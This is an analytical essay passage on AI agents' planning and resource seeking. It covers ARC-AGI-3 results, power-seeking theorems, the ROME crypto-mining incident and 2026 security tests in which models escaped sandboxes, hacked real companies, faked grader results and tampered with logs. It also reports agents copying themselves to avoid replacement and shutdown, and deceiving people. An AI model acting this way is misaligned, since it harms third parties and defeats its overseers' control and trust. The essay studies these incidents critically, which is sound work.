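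Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. At the "low" reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% when it kept its reasoning. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

At the maximum setting with retained reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood a game, although it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the organizers paid human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

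Other developers got high scores from older models by changing the harness. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this system and 95.35% with it, although the second figure includes reruns of the games that went badly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar system at 100%. Developers can study the public games while they build a harness, so these results are weaker evidence of how the systems handle unfamiliar games than scores on the hidden ones.

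### Smaller language models

Tufa Labs, whose small learning agent had won the preview, switched to a language model for the 2026 competition. ARC Prize (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* that the team's leading entry in June ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion adjustable numbers, on local hardware. The model played by writing and running short Python programs. The team found that handmade tools hurt performance and better base models improved it. The two runners-up also used an open language model. By December, Tufa Labs had won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

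That result bears on whether flexible goal pursuit needs large training compute, because the model was almost certainly trained with much less than 10^26 FLOP. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 600 trillion tokens to reach that amount. However, the model may have learned partly from the output of larger models, in which case its own training compute understates the compute needed to produce its abilities.

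Most small models do poorly in the official tests. In November, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 2.55%. The tests use different hidden games as well as different software, so the results don't prove that better software alone would raise those two models' scores to 70%. But they show that neither a model's size nor its official score reliably predicts what someone can build with it.

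### How much of the gap is stored knowledge

Facts about a particular game still help. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for the public games, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 96.42% after reading them. The post doesn't give a matching score without the manuals, so the size of the benefit is unclear. ARC Prize lists the next version, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 35% on hidden games, but the scores are hard to compare because both the model and the games differ.

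Pleines's small network, like KataGo, has no input for advice such as a manual. Language models can read that advice and connect it with what they see because of their broad training, which supports the generality link.

But knowledge of the specific games can't explain the best scores on hidden games, because no guides to them existed. The strongest models still needed fewer actions than people did. By late 2026, then, language models could plan in domains of this kind without having read about them, so it would be a mistake to attribute their success at *FireRed* mainly to walkthroughs.

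General knowledge is harder to separate. The language models have read about thousands of other games, so they may guess early on that a moving shape is an enemy or that a matching pattern opens a door. They also know how to test a hypothesis and write a program to simulate a set of rules. Developers may have trained the newer models on similar games too, because the format has been public since 2025. A fair test would compare models with and without this background, but removing all games and programming from pretraining would produce a very different model.

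AdA learned to work out new rules from varied practice, without reading anything, whereas the small *Pokémon* agents had only one game to learn from. Varied experience can therefore replace reading, at least within one family of worlds. The same language models, by contrast, play *FireRed*, solve ARC-AGI-3 and write software.

ARC-AGI-3 is itself a limited family of games. ARC Prize points out that they are deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In an open environment, an agent can't always undo a failed experiment by restarting the level.

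## ROME: an agent reported to have taken computing power during training

The third ability in flexible goal pursuit is obtaining resources. Success at *Pokémon* or ARC-AGI-3 is no evidence about this ability, because nothing an agent collects in those games is useful outside them. A much-discussed report about it comes from a team linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. While training a coding agent called ROME, the team found that its servers were mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked for, and attributed the mining to the agent.

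### Why resources help with many goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable goal-seeking system would try to protect itself, keep its goals from changing and acquire resources, even if nobody programmed it to, unless its designers took care to prevent this. An agent trying to win chess tournaments and one trying to cure a disease could both use more computing power, and switching either one off would keep it from achieving much. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned the idea into the thesis that Ngo later adopted, that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals.

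But resources take time and effort to get. An agent that has to add up a column of figures would waste effort by earning money first. The informal argument doesn't establish how many goals justify the effort.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical answer in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which reached its published form in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always acts in the best possible way. They define the *power* of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

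$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

R represents the goal and is a randomly drawn assignment of rewards to states. V* is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The formula subtracts the reward of s itself because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

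Suppose an agent stands between two rooms and cannot turn back once it has entered one. The left room has one exit and the right room has three. Each exit leads to a different place, where the agent stays forever. The reward in each of these four places is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is so close to 1 that only the final place matters.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | 1 | 3 |
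| Power | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Share of goals for which the room is the better choice | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In the left room the agent has only one exit, and the place behind it is worth 1/2 on average. In the right room it can choose the best of three places, which is worth 3/4 on average. Going left is better only when the left place is the best of the four, which happens one time in four.

The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly random. If any set of rewards makes left the better choice, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes right the better choice. So at least half of the ways to arrange the same rewards favor the right. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, whenever the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow the other. Being switched off resembles the left room because the agent stays in one state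 forever, so for most goals in such an environment the best policy is to avoid shutdown.

The word "tend" in the paper's title matters because the action that leads to more power is not always the best one. In one of the paper's environments, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is the best choice for only a third of the random goals. Gaining extra options can be a detour for an agent that could reach its goal directly. Turner reuses this example in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

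The theorem covers only the options inside the modeled environment. A good StarCraft agent gathers minerals because it needs them to make buildings and soldiers, which help with most ways of winning. It cannot seek money, because its environment contains none. If someone gave the agent a command line and an internet connection, its environment would include many more resources, and the theorem's reasoning could apply to those too.

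The theorem also assumes perfect agents and goals chosen without regard to what anyone wants. Developers train imperfect agents on rewards they choose, and those rewards may be among the minority for which extra resources are useless. For example, money will not help an agent whose whole reward depends on repairing a program inside a sealed test environment.

### What the developers reported

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly an engineering report on software for training agents, and it covers the incident in only a few paragraphs of a section about safety data. ROME is a language model that does programming jobs by running commands in a *sandbox*, a computer environment isolated from other systems. For reinforcement learning, the team selected about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from some 60,000 candidates. The agent earned a reward only if its work passed all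 of a task's tests.

The team first learned of a problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which people earn digital money by having computers do large amounts of arithmetic. The team suspected a break-in or a mistake in its network settings.

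But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the unusual traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to Wang and colleagues, the logs showed the model starting the steps that led to the traffic.

Wang and colleagues describe two of the actions in slightly more detail. The agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, using a type of connection that can let someone outside get past a firewall. It also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI training. The task instructions did not ask for either action, and the tasks did not require them. They conclude that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to do such things spontaneously, and call them "instrumental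 side effects" of its use of tools.

The team responded by searching all its logs for similar problems. It also built tasks with traps in them, such as a code-editing job where changing protected system files is a tempting shortcut. In other tasks, it hid hostile instructions in the prompt, the project's files or the tool descriptions. The team then produced examples of an agent completing these tasks safely, for use in later training.

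Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* both report that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. The team doesn't mention this change in its own account of the incident. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe a component that controls outgoing traffic and a separate network policy for each sandbox, but they don't explain how the connection got past these controls. The agent may have found a way around them, or they may have been off or too loose, in which case the agent didn't have to break out of anything.

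On their page for the released model, FutureLivingLab's *ROME-30B-A3B*, the developers promise rigorous testing against unauthorized access. Neither that page nor the technical report gives figures for how often the trained model still misbehaves.

### Explanations for the mining

Neither money nor computing power would have helped ROME with its task. Its reward came from passing tests, the team had removed tasks that relied on unstable outside services, and mining coins doesn't help repair programs. Nothing in the team's account shows how mining could have raised the reward, though Live Science describes it as a way to achieve a high one. Many readers still took the incident as proof of the theory of instrumental goals, believing that the agent had realized money or computing power would help and had gone to get some.

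An agent might still seek resources out of a general habit, or because it mistakenly believes they would be useful. Logs of the model's written reasoning could show this, but Wang and colleagues published none. They also did not report the commands, the tasks, the number of episodes or who would have received the coins. The phrase "instrumental side effects" is also ambiguous, because an agent does not usually pursue a side effect as a means to an end.

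The mining could instead have been an accident that training reinforced. Agents in reinforcement learning try many things, and most contribute nothing. ROME's training divides each episode into chunks that end when the agent uses a tool, and gives each chunk the credit

$$G_k = \gamma^{\Delta} \times R_{\text{final}}$$

where R is the final reward and Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end. The credit depends on how late a chunk comes, and not on whether it contributed to the result. If the agent started a mining program and then passed the tests anyway, the training would have made both more likely. With enough episodes such coincidences should average out, because useless steps are no more common in successes than in failures. A rare one could survive for a while, though.

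The agent is unlikely to have produced a working mining program by chance. It may have drawn on its training text, a possibility Live Science also raises. The team collected about a million software projects from GitHub, the code-sharing site, and command-line sessions from developer forums. Mining scripts and instructions for remote connections are common in such material. A model that loses track of its task may continue with something people often do on a powerful server, without having a goal of making money.

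The remaining possible explanation is an outside attacker. In a reply to sfv on *sfv's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asks why the team ruled out a malicious software package. The reader argues that the outside connection would be almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an attacker trying to get in.

This explanation fits the timing well. Coding agents often install software packages. If one of these packages contained a hidden mining program, the program would start whenever the agent installed or ran the package, so the traffic would coincide with the agent's use of tools. The logs would also show the agent taking the step that led to the traffic. The team dismissed a conventional break-in because of these coincidences, but they would appear whether the agent decided to mine or unknowingly installed a mining program.

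Attacks like this do happen. The security company Trend Micro analyzed mining software from campaigns aimed at Alibaba's cloud servers (*Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking*). In June 2026 China's cybersecurity response center warned that malicious add-ons for AI agents could get users to run mining software (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails*). But the developers had the full logs and presumably looked for an infected package. If the agent had typed an explicit command to mine, they would have had good reason to blame it.

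The unpublished logs could probably settle the matter. Mining software needs a payment address to receive the coins it earns, and knowing where that address came from would be especially informative.

| Explanation | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted resources | Written reasoning about a use for money or computing power, and an attempt to keep control of the coins |
| An accident that training reinforced | Mining that becomes more common as training goes on, with no stated purpose |
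| Imitation of training text | Commands that closely match published scripts, perhaps including a payment address from an example |
| A malicious package | An ordinary installation, and a payment address that the agent never typed |

More than one of these explanations may be true. For example, the agent could have learned the commands from text and repeated them because they happened to be rewarded. Given the published facts, imitation and a malicious package are more plausible than a plan to gain resources, because neither requires the agent to have had a use for the resources. But so few facts have been published that a small amount of log data could reverse this judgment.

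When Axios asked for comment in March 2026, neither the team nor Alibaba responded immediately.

### Which model it was

The technical report is not entirely clear about whether the agent was ROME, though most coverage assumes it was. The passage about the behavior refers repeatedly to reinforcement learning, which suggests a version of ROME in training. But it appears in the part of the report about collecting data, and according to its opening, the behavior arose while example episodes were being generated. Other models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, produced many of those examples for ROME to learn from. The team also writes that it used the resulting safety data in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so at least some of ROME's training happened after the behavior was found.

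If one of the larger models was responsible, the incident is not evidence of what a small model will do. Qwen3-Coder-480B uses 35 billion parameters for each token it processes, more than ten times as many as ROME. The following estimate therefore applies to the incident only if the agent was ROME.

### How much compute ROME took

ROME has about 30 billion parameters but uses only around 3 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that many parts of its network are alternatives ("experts"), and the model selects a few of them for each token. The rule of six operations per parameter for each training token applies only to the active parameters.

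The team built ROME on a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Wang and colleagues call it only "Qwen3-MoE", and the files FutureLivingLab released carry the same family label. The obvious match is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Qwen lists as having 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active. The Qwen Team trained all the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). With 3 billion active parameters, the rule gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The more exact 3.3 billion gives 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

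ROME's own developers then added further training:

| Stage | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining by the Qwen Team | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| Further pretraining on code and agent tasks | 0.8 trillion | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Fine-tuning on about a million examples | Not published | Probably below 5 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks | Not published | Unknown, probably small |

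The fine-tuning figure assumes that the team trained ROME once on each example and that every example was 262,144 tokens long, the maximum it allowed in testing. Most examples were surely shorter.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the agent has to generate its own episodes. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six more. For reinforcement learning to double ROME's total training compute, the agent would have needed to generate about 27 trillion tokens. If an episode averaged 100,000 tokens, that would be 135,000 attempts at each of the 2,000 tasks, which is hard to believe.

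The total is therefore around 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/29 of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. A cap of 10^26 FLOP or higher would not have applied to ROME, because 10^26 is about 140 times this total. The exact base model is uncertain, so the estimate could be somewhat off, but not by a factor of 140.

This total leaves out the larger models that produced examples for ROME and the earlier models that the Qwen Team used to generate trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text. Building an equivalent of ROME without any of those models would take more compute, but anyone can download several of them.

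With that small amount of extra training, ROME improved a lot as an agent. The table compares it with two Qwen3 models that specialize in code. Qwen3-Coder-30B is about the same size as ROME, and Qwen3-Coder-480B is one of the models ROME learned from.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-30B | ROME | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 46.3% | 57.4% | 65.2% |
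| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 13.5% | 24.7% | 27.0% |
| Average of six tests of tool use | 40.9% | 49.5% | 51.1% |
| Average of four tests of web research, shopping and everyday questions | 15.7% | 25.6% | 23.9% |

ROME comes close to a model sixteen times its size, and does slightly better in the last row. This supports the view that turning a knowledgeable model into an agent is a small extra step. Not counting reinforcement learning, whose compute is unknown, the step took 2 or 3% as much compute as the original pretraining. But ROME failed three quarters of the command-line jobs, so it was far from a reliable agent in an open environment.

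Whatever caused the mining, an agent trained with less than 1% of 10^26 FLOP can carry out a fair range of tasks on a computer. This counts against the compute link, at least for a modest level of generality. The generality link is unaffected, because ROME is a small general model rather than a specialist in computer networks. Its base model learned from text in 119 languages and dialects on a wide range of subjects.

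### Similar behavior in other agents

Other tests have found agents that seek resources or try to preserve themselves, though usually in situations that gave them a reason to do so. OpenAI described an early example in its 2024 system card for o1. During a hacking exercise, the computer the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the answer. Gaining this access let the model finish its task, so it fits the definition of an instrumental goal much better than ROME's mining does.

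*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for instrumental goals in language models. In one case, a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself. Copies could plausibly help it make money, so this case is again closer to the theory of instrumental goals than mining coins during a programming test.

In September 2026, Reuters published a review of 200 research documents on agents that run on Chinese models. According to *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026), the review found that agents lied, faked results and copied themselves in tests. The Reuters text in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) adds that some agents got around restrictions and hid their failures.

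The most detailed figures come from a third-hand summary in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг* (2026). In simulated bidding for contracts, agents from three Chinese companies gave false information about their abilities in 84 to 88% of sessions. Agents built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copied themselves to other computing environments after detecting a risk of being replaced. Agents also devised strategies to avoid a forced shutdown.

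The bidding study is about deception and has little to do with resources. The copying behavior is more relevant, because a copy on another machine gives an agent computing power and some protection against deletion. But the threat of replacement gave those agents a motive, whereas nothing in ROME's tasks is known to have suggested mining. The summary lists ROME among its cases, so the review does not separately confirm what happened at Alibaba.

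Axios also mentions an engineer, Dan Botero, whose personal agent decided without prompting to look for a job. An agent with vague instructions and access to a user's accounts may well treat earning money as part of being helpful, so we can't conclude much from this anecdote.

These cases make it credible that a language-model agent would acquire access or computing power when that helps with its task. But none of them repeats ROME's training, and none shows a model gathering resources it had no way to use in its task. The version of ROME that outsiders can download has already had the safety training that followed the incident. If it never mines cryptocurrency, that could mean the safety training worked or that the agent was never the cause.

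## Security tests in 2026 that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during security tests. In every case, people had given the models a narrow task on systems set aside for the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts with extracts from the models' written reasoning, so at least their cases are much better documented publicly than ROME's mining.

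### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's incidents all happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises, where a model has to find secret information, the "flag", on a target machine in a fictional scenario. Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several AI developers, built the exercises. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic says it told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag, and the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions.

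| Model | Assigned goal | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Retrieve a flag | Full control of an outside organization's machine, and one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application | The user records of a real company with almost the same name | The company's system stopped responding |
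| Claude Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company | 15 outside machines and a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Retrieve a flag | An unrelated organization's systems and files | It recognized a real company and stopped |

Anthropic found the first three incidents only when it searched its old records after OpenAI's disclosure. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review missed some other runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case among them. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

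Three of the four models left the exercise after they got stuck. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run while looking for the flag elsewhere.

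Mythos 5 got online within its first 30 actions. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, expecting the fictional company to install it. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and published the package. Anthropic believes the 15 machines that installed it all belonged to security companies that were checking new packages. One of them leaked the credentials that let Mythos 5 into the database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

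### How the models treated signs that the targets were real

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only about 1% of the pieces that way.

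Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had agreed to take part. When Anthropic paused the replayed run to ask whether the model had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that authorization, the model always acknowledged that its actions were not permitted.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to train the models to behave as intended). It revised that view in September, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and no goals beyond the assigned task.

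Much of the evidence for this comes from replays, in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through its run with something added:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | Little change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route |
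| Mythos 5 | A reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope | It stopped in 90% of replays, but in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct prohibition from the operator | 0% |
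| Research model | Permission to give up on a broken task without a penalty | It gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |

When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model had recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. This makes its original decision to stop look less reassuring.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues may explain why such capable agents were so careless about what was real. Under the theorem, an agent must know how its surroundings respond to its actions, but a real server and a perfect copy respond identically. The difference doesn't affect the search for a flag and matters only if the agent's goal also includes leaving outsiders unharmed. In five places, Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, although none of those steps was itself harmful.

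### Meta and Google

Irregular also ran the tests behind the Meta and Google incidents. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the task as another capture-the-flag exercise. According to Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta blamed the internet access on a "misconfiguration" by Irregular and promised a report. The model exploited a weakness in another organization's service. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the organization's systems. In its statement, Meta did not say what the model had been told about its surroundings or how the episode ended.

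Google's incidents happened in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini had to retrieve information from software run by a fictional company that again shared its name with a real one. The model had internet access, which Irregular had not intended. Gemini used basic techniques to break into three companies' systems and stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no information.

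### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a separate sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection was to an internal service for installing software, which the agents broke through to get online and also used to leave messages for one another. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved.

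Agents that were struggling with their tasks looked for solutions on outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. An OpenAI security alert on July 19 prompted the company to begin shutting down the tests, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. It later quarantined the model mainly responsible.

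Most of the agents had already found the correct flag by cheating. After reading about ExploitGym online, they believed the grader would check how they had found the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find something that would satisfy the check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

These agents could not plausibly claim to be in a simulation. One wrote that attacking a third party was "arguably unauthorized" but still favored the goal. Another hesitated, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Greenblatt reports that, unlike in Anthropic's cases, agents tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating past the scorer.

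### A fixed goal without a fixed domain

Finding a flag is about as narrow a goal as checkmate. AlphaZero stays on the board because its inputs, moves and reward are all confined to the game. A goal determines which outcome counts as success. In an open environment, an agent may pursue that outcome through any account, machine or money it can reach, so assigning a fixed goal does not fix the domain.

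The Irregular tests relied on a network setting to keep the agents inside the exercise and, at least in Anthropic's case, on a statement that the surroundings were simulated. The network setting was wrong and left the connection open. The statement could not enforce a boundary, and with the connection open it probably made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise. OpenAI had a working barrier, but its agents got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

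People can instruct an agent to stay within a domain, and Anthropic's replays show that this helps, much as changes of wording did in the chess experiment. But such an instruction works only while the agent gives it enough weight, whereas AlphaZero's list of legal moves always constrains it. For Mythos 5, the effect of a reminder faded within three turns.

The incidents involved all three abilities that make up flexible goal pursuit. The models accepted goals from people in plain language, and in the Anthropic cases those goals never changed. They planned across systems they had never encountered, and they obtained access and credentials to get the flag. Mythos 5's search for money is a much clearer example of an instrumental goal than ROME's mining, because the model's reasoning shows what the money was for.

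OpenAI's agents complicate this account because some of their goals changed. They took on goals from one another, and some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group. This behavior is closer to Omohundro's prediction that agents will seek resources useful for many goals. It also shows that an agent that can take on new goals may accept them from a source other than its operator.

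### Configuration errors and the behavior behind them

Some observers think the incidents reveal more about poor containment than about AI agents. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, takes this view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* and argues that familiar security practices still determine the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objects that Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents would not have happened without prompting. Kerns likewise attributes Google's incidents to human error.

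They are right about the immediate cause in the Irregular tests. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But an open connection doesn't explain why Gemini stopped when it recognized real companies and Opus 4.7 did not. A configuration error also can't explain incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Ortutay reports that in one of them, an agent created false online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

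Training seems to have a large effect on whether a model acts harmfully in security tests. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary exercises, because here an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. The two newer models also did harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Still, Mythos 5.1 did much better than the older Mythos 5, so greater capability need not make an agent more reckless. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, which it now considers a mistake.

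The OpenAI case alarmed outside researchers more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with Redwood Research. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Better containment would be a good response to these incidents, but it wouldn't change the agents' tendency to look for ways around obstacles.

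### How much generality and compute the break-ins required

These models needed broad knowledge of computers, because they had to work with login pages, databases, cloud accounts and software registries that nobody had prepared them for. It is harder to judge whether they also needed knowledge of other subjects, because every model involved was general-purpose.

An agent specialized in computer networks might have managed the simpler break-ins, since both Claude and Gemini relied largely on basic techniques. Since the 1980s, self-spreading programs called worms have broken into machines that their creators never listed, and most worms learn nothing. This counts somewhat against the generality link, because entering unfamiliar systems does not always require a general agent.

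But a worm can't make a new plan when its author's plan runs out. Mythos 5 revised its plan several times, using its knowledge of email, phone numbers and payments. OpenAI's agents read a research paper, guessed how a grader worked, divided up tasks and argued about ethics. A specialist agent would need a good deal of general knowledge to do the same, and training on computer networks alone might not supply it. The longer incidents therefore support a link between generality and flexible goal pursuit, but confirming it would require testing a capable specialist.

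None of the four companies gives a figure for training compute in its public account of the incidents, though OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. These may include some of the Claude models involved in the incidents, but Kaplan does not name them.

The companies have published a little more about inference compute. Each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI said its models used a "substantial amount" of computing power to get internet access, according to DW. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning did most of the damage, and that the message board let the agents pool computing power from runs that were meant to be separate. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to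 have comparable capabilities soon.

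## How training compute and agent training affect the length of tasks

Anthropic's models worked for many hours on each of the runs that ended in break-ins. An agent that loses track of its task after a few minutes could not have done this, because longer tasks give it more chances to make mistakes and more need to notice and fix them. The length of task an agent can finish therefore partly indicates how well it plans. It is also one of the few measures of agent ability that researchers have compared directly with training compute.

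### How METR measures length

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

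GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) noted that its task suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

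The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

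### A model that links length to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect the growth of AI time horizons. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, which measures how much a given method gets out of each operation:

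$$Y = F(A \cdot C)$$

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use their own compute, E:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here λ sets how much extra experimental compute speeds up progress, and a larger β means that new improvements get harder to find as the old ones accumulate. Once the growth of A has settled down, the two equations give

$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\log C}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d\log E}{dt}\right)$$

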